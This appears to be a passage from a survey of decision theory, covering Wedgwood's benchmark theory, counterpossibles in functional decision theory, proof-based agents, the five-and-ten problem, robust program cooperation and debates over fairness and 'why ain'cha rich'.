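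Deliberational CDT does better. As the agent leans towards pressing, p, her credence that she is a psychopath, rises until she reaches equilibrium at 10%. If only psychopaths press and everyone who refrains is sane, she then has a 10% chance of pressing. Soares and Levinstein consider this close to the right answer, but they think the theory does badly in the Murder Lesion case, where a hit is worth 10 and a miss −30. Shooting and holding fire have equal expected value when the agent is 25% confident that she has the lesion. If shooting is an almost perfect sign of the lesion, she shoots about a quarter of the time and nearly always misses, for an average of about −7.5, whereas an agent who never shot would get 0.

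Wedgwood's solution combines a causal idea with an evidential one. Like a causal theorist, he thinks that an agent should compare her options only within each state of the world that she can't affect, because whether she is in a good state or a bad one is not up to her. Like an evidential theorist, he makes the probability of each state conditional on the option. For each state S he sets a benchmark b(S), the average value of the available options in that state, and scores an option a by how far it can be expected to exceed the benchmark:

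Score(a) = Σ_S P(S | a) × (U(a in S) − b(S))

In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is $500 above the benchmark and one-boxing $500 below it whatever the opaque box holds, so the agent takes both. In Egan's case, pressing scores −45 and refraining −5, so she refrains. (Wedgwood later changes −90 to −100, which gives the same verdict.)

The formula also handles Death in Damascus without the agent cycling between options. When fleeing costs $1,000, staying scores −$499,500 and fleeing scores −$500,500, so the agent stays. If fleeing is free and Ahmed's coin is on offer, the coin scores about −$0.67 and each city about −$500,000, so she buys the coin.

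A benchmark agent avoids several of the causal agent's mistakes, but under this simple form of the theory she still buys a box from Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, a purchase on which she should expect to lose money. Declining scores worse because a buyer who declines should expect that both boxes are full and that she is passing up $2. If the seller's errors are divided equally between the other two predictions, buying scores about −$0.71 and declining about −$1.08.

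Wedgwood himself worries about choices with more than two options. Suppose a predictor put $100 in the left box and $120 in the right if she foresaw "left", but $1,000 in the left and $500 in the right if she foresaw "right". With only these two options, left scores −10 and right −250, so left is better. But an agent could always do something terrible, such as give all her money to a politician she despises. If enough such options lower the benchmark to −$100,000 in both states, left scores 100,100 and right 100,500, so right is better. Wedgwood therefore proposes leaving out options that the agent is virtually certain she will never choose, along with any that another option dominates.

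Even then, adding an option can change how she ranks the others. He describes three boxes with these contents:

| | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Second state | $900 | $0 | $1,800 |

If the agent chooses A or B, the second state is 90% likely, and if she chooses C, the first state is 90% likely. In pairs, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. When all three are available, C is never worse than A and sometimes better, so A is ruled out, and B is chosen because it beats C. The agent would therefore choose A over B, but switch to B if C were also available. Many decision theorists think a rational ranking can't depend on extra options in this way. Wedgwood accepts the result because he considers a choice among three options a different situation from a choice between two.

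His theory also keeps the causal verdict in a case that Soares and Levinstein designed to defeat every standard version of CDT. In Death on Olympus, life is worth $1,000 and the agent may stay in Damascus, go to Aleppo for free or pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. If she dies on Olympus, she talks with the gods, which makes that outcome worth $500 overall. Surviving there is worth −$1. Wherever Death is, at least one of the cities is better than Olympus:

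| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damascus | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Aleppo | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Olympus | −$1 | −$1 | $500 |

Both cities are always better than climbing Olympus, since dying in either is worth $0, a dollar more than surviving on Olympus. Causal agents therefore rule out the climb and die with nothing, while evidential and logical agents climb and get $500. This is strong evidence to anyone who already doubts dominance reasoning. But a convinced two-boxer has accepted the same kind of result in Newcomb's problem, and so has little new reason to change their mind.

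### How Death decides whom to warn

A functional agent facing Death in Damascus supposes each output of her decision function in turn, and both her journey and Death's prediction change with it. If the output is "stay", she dies in Damascus, and if it is "flee", she dies in Aleppo and is $1,000 poorer. She therefore stays, and thinking further about where she is going gives her no reason to reconsider. She also buys Ahmed's coin, because Death's prediction can fail only if she does. An evidential agent makes the same choices in both cases.

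This answer assumes that Death will come for her whatever she does. An updateless agent needs a policy for responding to warnings, so she first has to ask when Death gives them. Yudkowsky points out that Death can't simply warn everyone who is about to die and always be right, because someone due to die in Damascus might flee on hearing the warning and survive.

He considers two rules that Death could follow. Under both, Death checks each day whether the person would die the next day if warned, and warns them if so. If not, Death says nothing under the first rule, and the person may still die without warning. Under the second rule, Death spares them.

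Suppose that on a given day the agent has a 2% chance of a fatal accident waiting for her in Damascus and, independently, a 1% chance of one in Aleppo. She stays in Damascus unless Death warns her. Her chance of dying then depends on her policy:

| Policy when warned | Death keeps silent otherwise | Death spares her otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 2% | 2% |
| Flee to Aleppo | 2.98% | 1% |

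Under the first rule, if she flees whenever Death warns her, she is exposed to the accidents in both cities. He warns her about those in Aleppo, so she travels to them, and he keeps silent about those in Damascus, so she stays there. She does better to stay when warned. Under the second rule, if she flees when warned, only an accident in Aleppo can kill her, so she should go to the safest place she can find, even though she knows on the way that she will die there.

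The original story doesn't specify which rule Death follows, so it doesn't determine what an updateless agent should do. A causal agent doesn't need to know the rule once she has met Death, because it can't change what is already written in the book.

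## Whether a logically impossible supposition can be given a probability

An agent following functional decision theory scores every output her decision function might give, although a deterministic function has only one output for each input. There is no possible world in which it gives a different one. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from such an impossibility a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of functional decision theory, compared with causal decision theory, is that it lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossibles.

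The usual theory of counterfactuals doesn't supply a probability for an impossible supposition. On Lewis's account, "if A were true, B would be true" depends on what happens in the nearest worlds where A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, and the conditional counts as true by convention, whatever B is. Williamson (2015) defends this view in *Counterpossibles*. He accepts that some of these conditionals look false, but thinks people judge them with a rule of thumb that sometimes misleads.

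The expected-utility formula fails under the orthodox view. Suppose a player knows that her function outputs "one box". The view then makes true all four conditionals of the form "if it output 'two boxes', she would get X", where X is $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000 or nothing. Each outcome has probability 1, so the formula adds the four amounts and scores two-boxing at $2,002,000, against $990,000 for one-boxing. If her function outputs "two boxes" instead, one-boxing scores $2,002,000, so the formula favors whichever option she doesn't take.

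Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty of reasoning from logically impossible suppositions as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People can also think about what others would have predicted about them if they had decided differently. And an agent who follows functional decision theory needs to evaluate only a narrow class of counterpossibles, those about how predictions of her would change.

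The comparison with mathematicians only partly holds. A mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can treat its falsity as an open possibility, and an agent who is still deliberating can treat different outputs of her own as open in the same way. But if she already knows her output, it is less clear what she is doing when she supposes a different one.

### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz has three worries about such suppositions. He starts with proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians suppose something impossible, such as that there is a largest prime. If there were, multiplying all the primes together and adding one would give a number that none of them divides, so there would have to be a prime larger than the largest. Mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If functional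 agents suppose things in this way, they must accept that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million.

The essay *Contaminated Worlds Theory* makes an explicitly speculative proposal. If supposing a certain output makes everything provable, including 0 = 1, the agent can recognise that supposition as contradictory and discard it. This would then leave only the output that FDT recommends. But FDT is supposed to reach its recommendation by comparing the outputs, so the agent would have to finish the comparison before she could tell which ones to discard.

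Schwarz also doubts that the revised probabilities would still be probabilities. An agent who supposes that her function has a different output presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, because otherwise she couldn't work anything out. But those axioms entail that her function doesn't have that output. So she is certain of both the axioms and something that contradicts them, which the laws of probability forbid.

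For this reason Schwarz doubts that Joyce's representation theorem carries over to FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares say it does. The theorem requires the supposition to yield coherent probabilities and to make the supposed act certain. The second requirement fails in the blackmail case, because an agent whose function outputs "refuse" probably never gets a threat to refuse. Choosing whole policies might satisfy the second requirement, since a policy can be in force even if no threat arrives, but it doesn't help with the first.

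The remaining worry is whether supposing that FDT gives a different output for one problem also changes its outputs for others. Lewis's small miracle is one event at one time, whereas "FDT outputs A for problem P" has no date or place. Suppose that FDT in fact outputs B for P and B′ for a different problem, P′. If supposing that FDT outputs A for P also changes its output for P′, FDT could recommend an act in P because of the benefits of a different act in P′.

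Even for a simple sum, supposing a different result doesn't determine what else would change. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* lists several ways to suppose that 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336. Addition might behave normally except for that pair of numbers, in which case 1 + 6288 + 1047 could still be 7336 and the order of adding would matter. The plus sign might stand for another operation, such as subtraction, which would change many other sums. Or the numeral "1048" might refer to some other number, which would leave arithmetic unaffected.

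### Drawing the dependence by hand

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities supposing that sentence is true. They couldn't define one, so their formula takes a graph of logical dependence as given.

This avoids some of Schwarz's worries within the model. The node for the decision function is a variable with several possible values, and the graph doesn't contain the arithmetic that would rule out all but one of them. The probabilities therefore stay coherent, and supposing a different value doesn't create a contradiction from which anything would follow. Anything the node's arrows don't lead to stays fixed. But whoever draws the graph has already decided what the impossible supposition would change.

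Soares and Fallenstein show that an agent's decision can depend on whether there is an arrow from her algorithm to her opponent's act. In their example, the opponent does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player $2, mutual defection pays each $1, and lone defection pays the defector $3 and the other player nothing. With the arrow, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = $1.60 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = $1.40, so she cooperates. Without the arrow, defecting is worth $1 more whatever the opponent does, so she defects.

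In this example the arrow is easy to justify because the description says that the opponent copies the agent. Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent would find the arrow from a detailed physical model of the world. She would need to identify the algorithms that the molecules carry out, and recognise her own even if someone had written it in another programming language or deliberately disguised it. She would also need to know how her output affects algorithms that never refer to hers, such as those of people who predict her with a rough model. Pearl worked out how to infer the arrows in causal graphs from observation and experiment, but nobody has done this for logical dependence.

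### Searching for proofs

Proof-based decision theory tries to do without the graph. If the agent and her environment are both programs, the way the environment depends on the agent is a mathematical fact, and the agent can look for a proof of it. Soares and Fallenstein give a version that uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers in which one can also state facts about programs:

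1. List the possible outcomes from best to worst, and list the available policies.
2. Starting with the best outcome, check for each policy whether Peano arithmetic proves "if the agent's program outputs this policy, the environment's program produces this outcome".
3. Return the first policy for which there is such a proof. If there is none for any policy and outcome, return the first policy on the list.

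Suppose a blackmailer has a copy of the agent's source code. Giving in costs $100 million, and refusing once threatened costs $150 million. The agent first looks for a way to lose nothing. There is no proof that paying achieves this, because a blackmailer who foresees payment makes the threat. There is a proof that refusing does, because the blackmailer runs the same program, sees that it refuses and leaves the agent alone. So the agent refuses. The proof has to find every copy of the agent's program, however well hidden, so the agent doesn't need a separate method for locating them. (Checking whether a proof exists at all is more than any real computer can do in general, and Soares and Fallenstein intend the algorithm as a definition of the best policy, not as software.)

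The algorithm can go wrong because, in formal arithmetic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Consider a program that always outputs "Low". Peano arithmetic can prove that the program doesn't output "Medium", and therefore that if it outputs "Medium", the best possible outcome follows. Someone using the algorithm to find this program's best policy may conclude that it is "Medium", although "High" is better.

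### The five-and-ten problem

An agent who reasons this way about herself can make an even simpler mistake. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe a program that may take either $5 or $10, and whose payoff is the amount it takes. It spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y". It takes the $5 if it finds a proof of one where x is greater than y, and otherwise takes the $10.

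If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though this procedure looks safe. Let S be the statement "if it takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose S is provable. The program finds a proof, sees that 5 is greater than 0 and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of S is true. It doesn't take the $10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
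3. The proof system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if S is provable, S is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system then also proves S, and the program finds the proof.

In symbols, the theorem is □(□S → S) → □S, where □S means "S is provable". Demski and Garrabrant call the result a spurious proof. The proof contains no error, but the conditional it proves is true only because the program takes the $5, which makes the "if" clause false. It is therefore a mistake to treat the conditional as information about what taking the $10 would bring. Further reasoning doesn't help, because the proof makes the program behave in a way that confirms it.

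*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first raising the problem, and constructs an agent that accepts proofs from outside. The agent checks them carefully, but someone can still mislead it by supplying a valid proof of this kind.

One proposed fix is to search for short proofs first. In this case, the program would quickly prove that taking $10 yields $10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer as the environment becomes more complicated. In a complicated enough environment, a spurious proof may be the shortest.

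Vladimir Nesov suggested a different repair, which theorists call "playing chicken with the universe". The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some act, and if it finds one, it immediately takes that act. A proof system that proves only truths therefore can't prove in advance that the agent won't take the $10, and the spurious argument depends on such a proof.

Oddly, the agent evaluates an act it won't take by imagining that its safety rule has been triggered, much as an evidential agent might evaluate taking $100 by imagining that a cosmic ray had hit her. The imagined situation is a non-standard model of arithmetic, which satisfies all the axioms but contains extra, infinitely large numbers. Some of these numbers can behave like a code for a "proof" of something that has no real proof. In such a model, the agent takes the act because it has found a "proof" that it won't.

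Later work showed that the extra rule isn't always necessary. An agent that uses Soares and Fallenstein's best-to-worst search on itself avoids the trap without it. If the agent picks a policy because of a proof that it leads to a certain outcome, then the "if" clause is true and the agent gets that outcome. A spurious proof that taking $10 yields nothing does no harm either, because the agent first looks for a way to get $10 and finds one.

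The repaired agent still depends on proofs about what its policies lead to. Such proofs may not exist if the environment is random or if other agents are searching for proofs about this one. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a game by Vladimir Slepnev in which being good at proofs is a disadvantage. A person and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The person writes 9, trusting the agent to predict this, and the agent does predict it and writes 1.

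### What programs can achieve by proof

Proofs have produced a more impressive result in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player is a program that can read the other's source code before choosing. Several game theorists independently proposed a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies cooperate, and no opponent can exploit them. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this cooperation is fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other.

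In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. They credit Slepnev with the proof, by Löb's theorem, that two FairBots cooperate. The argument requires only that each program cooperates when it finds a proof that the other will, so it also works if the two are written in different programming languages and, in many cases, even if they use different systems of axioms.

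FairBot is also unexploitable, which means that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects, provided that its proof system proves only truths. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, when it could have defected and got more. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things about its opponent:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot. For this it uses Peano arithmetic.
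- The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For this it uses Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

PrudentBot needs the extra axiom to recognise FairBot as a suitable partner. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Ruling out such a proof requires the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

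| | Against a program that always cooperates | Against a program that always defects | Against a differently written version of itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical-code program | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |

PrudentBot and FairBot also cooperate with each other. These programs search through unlimited numbers of proofs, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* extends the result to programs that only search proofs up to a fixed length. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers have since formalised this kind of reasoning in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and built an automated pipeline that writes proofs of cooperation for pairs of programs. The survey also describes programs that simulate their opponent and respond to what it does, instead of using proofs. They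 occasionally act without simulating, so that two of them don't simulate each other forever.

Barasz and colleagues think that provability offers a real framework for counterfactual reasoning. Their results show that similar reasoning can support cooperation between agents that don't affect each other, even when the agents aren't exact copies. But FairBot searches for a proof of what its opponent will in fact do, and follows a fixed rule when it finds one. It never considers what would happen if its own output were different. PrudentBot comes closer to considering what its opponent would do if PrudentBot defected, but it instead checks what the opponent does against DefectBot, a different program that really does defect.

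*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a program that reasons about its own output. It cooperates if it can prove that its cooperation implies its opponent's. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other. A spurious proof can't cause it to cooperate with a defector, because once it cooperates, the "if" clause is true and the opponent must cooperate too. But the program needs to evaluate only one option, whereas an agent maximising expected utility has to compare several, including those it won't take.

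### Probabilities for unproved statements

The laws of probability normally give every provable statement a probability of 1, so an agent that knows a program's code cannot be uncertain about its output. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, a method that allows this uncertainty. It treats the probability of each mathematical statement as a price in a market, where the traders are simple programs that buy and sell bets on the statements. The method sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, and the prices become reasonable long before anyone has a proof.

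An agent that uses this method can be unsure of its own output while it deliberates, so it can calculate the expected result of taking the $10 by ordinary conditioning, without dividing by zero. If it also gives probability 1 to everything already proved, and keeps its probabilities consistent with simple logic, it gets the original five-and-ten problem right. This is because it has a proof that taking $10 yields $10, so the probability of getting $10, conditional on taking it, is 1.

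The problem returns when the consequences of an act are harder to prove. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that has become rich enough to influence the prices. The trader bets that if the agent takes a certain act, the result will be bad. The agent sees the low expected value and does something else. Because the bet was conditional on the act, the trader keeps its money and can make the same bet next time. The agent never finds out what the act would have led to, so it never corrects the mistake.

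The obvious remedy is for the agent to try every act occasionally, which is called epsilon-exploration. Demski and Garrabrant explain that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about the others. It could do something else whenever it is too sure of what it will do. Adding doubt about the situation or the hardware isn't enough. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still go wrong within that 95%, and doubt about the hardware brings back the cosmic-ray problem.

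Exploration has its own drawback, because it shows what happens when an agent acts unpredictably. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who wouldn't steal. A single random theft might go well, since the interviewer couldn't have foreseen it and might not think it worth punishing. A settled policy of stealing would lose the agent the job. An agent that learned from its random thefts would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about stealing on purpose. It would make this mistake in just the kind of case logical decision theories are meant for, where someone predicts the agent.

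Conditioning on one's own output also turns the theory into a form of EDT. If a lesion inclines people towards smoking, learning that one's function outputs "smoke" may be evidence of the lesion. A functional theorist could try to count only evidence about the outputs of other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion because it isn't an algorithm. Critics have replied with a case in which an algorithm checks people for the lesion, damages the health of those who have it and makes them more inclined to smoke. The agent's output is then evidence about that algorithm's output, so the restricted theory implies that she shouldn't smoke.

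### Supposing something possible instead

Schwarz doesn't see why the supposition has to be impossible. An agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". This is an ordinary proposition, because there are possible agents who choose A. Those agents may not follow FDT, but he doesn't think that matters.

Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, develops this idea with a distinction from the philosophy of language. "The number of planets might have been nine" is true if "the number of planets" means however many planets there are (the *de dicto* reading). The sentence is false if the phrase refers to the number eight (the *de re* reading), since eight couldn't have been nine. "My decision algorithm" has the same two readings. If the phrase means whichever algorithm the agent uses, its output could have been different,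 because she might have used a different algorithm, but if it refers to the particular function she in fact uses, that function couldn't have had another output.

Yudkowsky and Soares rejected a similar proposal because the predictor has modelled the function the agent actually uses. This isn't a problem on the *de dicto* reading, because in a world where the agent uses a different algorithm, the predictor examined that algorithm. Kocurek argues that this reading still recommends taking one box, smoking in the lesion case and staying in Damascus.

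He adds that the impossible supposition is needed only if the agent is certain that she would use the same algorithm whatever its output. Hardly anyone has this certainty, because people can't see how their own decision-making works. But a program that can read its source code might have it, and so might a theorist so convinced of FDT that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended. Yudkowsky and Soares write as though their agents know they follow FDT.

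The *de dicto* reading gives the agent ordinary probabilities, but it seems to lose one of the results FDT was meant to deliver, which is cooperation between twins. Twins who developed separately may happen to use the same algorithm. If one had used a different algorithm, there is no obvious reason why the other would have too. So on this reading the agent should take one box when the predictor has examined her, but should not cooperate with her twin. Updateless CDT gives the same two verdicts. To justify cooperating, she would have to suppose that both twins used a different algorithm, and she would need a reason to change both.

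The supposition must also cover how she came to be a different kind of agent. If her upbringing made her a two-boxer, it might have been different in a world where she takes one box, and that could have changed many other things. A causal rule for choosing the nearest world can keep her past fixed until shortly before the predictor examined her. The proposal's main attraction is that this is a familiar kind of problem with familiar kinds of answer.

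Demski and Garrabrant explain why such questions look easier from outside the problem. An agent's designer can try different programs in the same problem and see which does best. She has already divided the world into the agent and the rest of the world. An agent inside the problem can't observe how the rest of the world would respond to a different program in its place. It would still have to work out what the rest of the world includes, such as whether its twin is part of it.

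For agents who do know their own algorithm, Kocurek thinks counterpossibles are less hopeless than critics suppose. Of the existing accounts he lists, some add impossible worlds to the usual ordering of worlds by similarity, and some add mathematical facts to causal models. He prefers an account on which people who suppose something impossible temporarily reinterpret their words.

This lets Kocurek answer Schwarz's worry about coherence. Suppose an agent imagines that a statement and its negation are both true. If "not" has its ordinary meaning, she breaks the laws of probability by giving both a probability of 1. But Kocurek distinguishes the agent's "not" from the theorist's, and hers may follow different rules in the scenario she imagines. The theorist can say she is certain that both of her sentences are true under that interpretation, without accepting a contradiction himself. The probabilities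 obey the usual laws when he states them in his own language.

Coherence aside, an agent still has to decide which interpretations to consider. Kocurek says that only some are reasonable and that the context determines which, but he doesn't offer a general rule and accepts that the problem remains to that extent. For artificial agents, he suggests using machine learning to find the graphs or similarity orderings that lead to the most utility in a range of typical situations. This might work well in practice, but an ordering that succeeds in those situations might still give the wrong answer in an unusual one, where the choice of theory matters most.

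### When two systems run the same algorithm

Even a perfect theory of impossible suppositions wouldn't determine which physical systems depend on a given function. Yudkowsky and Soares explain dependence with two calculators that work out the same sum. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill uses a different pair to question whether there is always a fact about what depends on a function. One calculator is normal, and the other, from a foreign country, is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the normal one doesn't.

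If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two calculators run different algorithms. If the sign marks positive numbers in that country, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks the physical processes alone don't determine which description is correct. If so, whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm may depend on how someone chooses to interpret the predictor's symbols.

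Defenders of FDT have a good reply to this example. A person who doesn't know the sum can learn it from either display if she knows how the two are related. If the sum had been different, both displays would have been different. The agent needs to know that the second display depends on the sum, and it does under both interpretations, so it doesn't matter whether we say the calculators run "the same" algorithm.

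A similar argument can work for programs. Twins play a prisoner's dilemma, one in a red room and one in a blue room. Their programs are written in two languages that are identical except that capital and small letters swap roles. One twin assumes that her own program cooperates. The colour of the room plays no special part in her calculation, so she can swap "red" and "blue" throughout and get a valid calculation for the other room. She can also prove that translating a program from one language to the other never changes what it does. It follows that her twin cooperates. The same reasoning shows that if she defects, her twin does too.

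This method needs an exact translation between the programs, and most real cases don't have one. A brother, a later version of the same software or a predictor with a rough model of the agent runs a program similar to the agent's but not identical. Critics ask what it means to say that these programs' outputs would change if the agent's did. Functional theorists can't answer by appealing to correlation, because they distinguish it from dependence. The critics conclude that FDT gives no definite verdict even in Newcomb's problem if the predictor isn't running an exact simulation.

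That conclusion may be too strong. The predictor's model can contain the same steps of reasoning as the agent even if it leaves out much else about her, and an agent can be uncertain how closely the two match. Some defenders therefore recommend treating sameness as a matter of probability. Demski and Garrabrant describe the natural idea that an agent has full logical control over exact copies of herself and less control over others as the correlation with her weakens, but they don't have an answer for how this would work. Being unsure whether two algorithms match makes sense only if there is a definite fact about whether they do. There is such a fact for exact copies and translations, but it isn't obvious what it would be for a brother.

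### Whether causal suppositions are any better

Logical decision theorists reply that causal theorists also ask agents to imagine things that can't happen. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is never wrong. A causal agent takes both boxes, leaves with $1,000, and says that she would have left with nothing if she had taken one box. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that she is describing a perfect predictor who made a mistake. They say that a causal agent imagines her physical act changing while the output of her decision function stays the same, which they call an impossible intervention.

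A related complaint concerns physics. If the laws of nature are deterministic, Lewis's nearest world in which the agent acts differently contains a small miracle. A comment quoted in *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic* describes a demon that destroys the universe if anything violates the laws of physics. Nothing ever does, so the demon should not affect anyone's decisions. But a causal agent who imagines acting differently through a miracle would have to imagine the demon then destroying the universe.

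Schwarz denies that CDT needs impossible propositions. He says that a player who considers taking one box considers a scenario in which her decision function outputs "one box" and she acts accordingly. Her function in that scenario may differ from the one she actually uses. She doesn't imagine that the function outputs "two boxes" while her hand takes one. He says that the theories of Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms clearly avoid impossible propositions, and that Pearl's plausibly does too.

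The answer works for those theories because a world with a small miracle breaks the actual laws of nature but contains no contradiction. Even the perfect predictor's mistake is impossible only given the stipulation that she never errs. The probabilities a causal agent uses are therefore coherent, and Schwarz's first two worries don't arise for the agent. The answer doesn't cover causal theorists who respond to Elga's puzzle about determinism by adding impossible worlds, as Williamson and Sandgren suggest. Those theorists also need an account of impossible suppositions.

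Logical theorists can still reply that the possibility of a different act doesn't settle what would happen if it were chosen. Many possible worlds contain that act, and causal theorists need a rule for deciding which is nearest. Lewis adopted his rule partly to exclude backtracking. Pearl's interventions face a similar problem, because it is hard to explain what an intervention is without already using the idea of a cause. So causal theorists also rely on a rule that the word "if" doesn't supply.

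But they can test much of what their rule implies by experiment, as a doctor does by assigning treatments at random, whereas no experimenter can make a fixed program return a different output for the same input.

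## Whether ending up richer shows that a choice was rational

Since logical theorists can't test their suppositions by experiment, they often compare results instead. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers leave with far more money on average than two-boxers. Two-boxers accept this and can foresee it, so one-boxers ask them the standard question, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

### Rachel's answer to Irene

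James Joyce gave the best-known causal reply in 1999, using a version of the problem without boxes. On Monday, a rich psychologist stops a woman on her way to the bank and offers her a $1,000 bill. The Friday before, he paid $1,000,000 into her account if he predicted she would refuse the bill, and nothing if he predicted she would accept it. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, praises this version for making it obvious that refusing the bill brings her nothing.

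In Joyce's dialogue, which Yudkowsky quotes at length, Rachel takes the bill and Irene refuses it. Irene, now a millionaire, asks Rachel why she isn't rich too. Rachel answers that the psychologist knew she was the type who takes the money, so $1,000 was the most she could have got. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce says Rachel can admit that she does, because she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice". Irene took $1,000,000 when she could have had $1,001,000, while Rachel took $1,000 when her only alternative was nothing.

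In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells similarly separates doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which causal theorists choose from a five-star menu, while evidential theorists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causal theorists eat better, but this is no evidence for their theory. He concludes that comparing riches is relevant only if everyone faces the same choice. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow (2021) has a causal theorist argue that the sign of rationality is how much wealth an agent creates in the long run, not how much she has. By that standard Rachel did better, since her choice added $1,000 to what she would otherwise have had.

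Joyce's Rachel also says that nothing she does now can alter her type. Yudkowsky replies that her type is just the output of her decision procedure, which she is now working out. On his view, she ends up as the type who takes the money only because she leaves the consequences of her type out of the calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares add that if the world is deterministic, a causal agent can perform only one act, just as a function can have only one output. So if determinism prevents Rachel from controlling her type, it also prevents her from controlling her act.

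That answers an objection based on determinism, but Rachel's complaint is about timing. The psychologist made his deposit on Friday, and she doesn't act until Monday. To persuade her, Irene would have to show that rational choice should take into account consequences of an agent's type that came before the choice, and Irene's bank balance doesn't show this.

### What makes a problem fair

Rachel's defence would be complete if the psychologist were just prejudiced against rational people, and predictors with such prejudices are easy to invent. Yudkowsky describes one called Omicron, who hits causal agents with a sledgehammer whatever they choose. Another, Upsilon, fills the opaque box only for agents who decide by alphabetical order, so anyone who one-boxes for a better reason finds it empty. The alphabetical agents get the million because "one-box" comes before "two-box", but nobody thinks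 this is a reason to make decisions alphabetically.

Newcomb's predictor is different because she doesn't care why a player takes one box. She gives the million to evidential agents, logical agents and agents who choose alphabetically. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, she "doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." Greene agrees that she doesn't reward irrationality, since she rewards a predicted choice. Greene thinks that anyone who considers two-boxing rational should accept that rational agents do worse here.

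Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem, including what she would do in circumstances that don't arise. They think FDT does at least as well as EDT and CDT in every fair problem, and say they haven't managed to construct an intuitively fair one where FDT does worse.

A penalty for following FDT is unfair by this definition. The discussion *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* includes the example of a government that tortures everyone who believes in FDT, and the reply that one can invent a similar world to punish the followers of any theory. Greene makes the same point with a flu drug trial. If someone poisons all the patients who take the drug, a placebo will do better, but that doesn't make the drug less effective.

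It is harder to classify as fair or unfair a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. She responds to how the agent would behave rather than to the agent's decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares don't count her as fair, because the behaviour she rewards belongs to a different problem. But Yudkowsky's introduction for philosophers uses a wider definition of fairness, which lets payoffs depend on how the agent would behave in any situation. By that definition the mind reader is fair, and an agent who might meet either her or Newcomb's predictor has to choose a policy with both in mind.

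A footnote by Yudkowsky and Soares describes the most awkward test, in which someone has a copy of a functional agent and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy. The functional agent loses unless she can randomise in a way the copy doesn't match, while causal and evidential agents might win. Yet the punishment depends only on what a player does. If the copy takes the left-hand path, anyone who takes the right-hand path escapes, whatever her reasons.

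Yudkowsky and Soares think this game is intuitively unfair to the functional agent. They would compare her result with a causal agent's in a corresponding game, where players must act differently from a copy of the causal agent. But they don't know how to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into an equivalent problem for another, or whether an equivalent always exists. They also admit that they have no formal criterion for fairness, and that they don't know whether FDT is the best decision theory or how to define "best" formally. Without these definitions, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem is a conjecture supported by examples.

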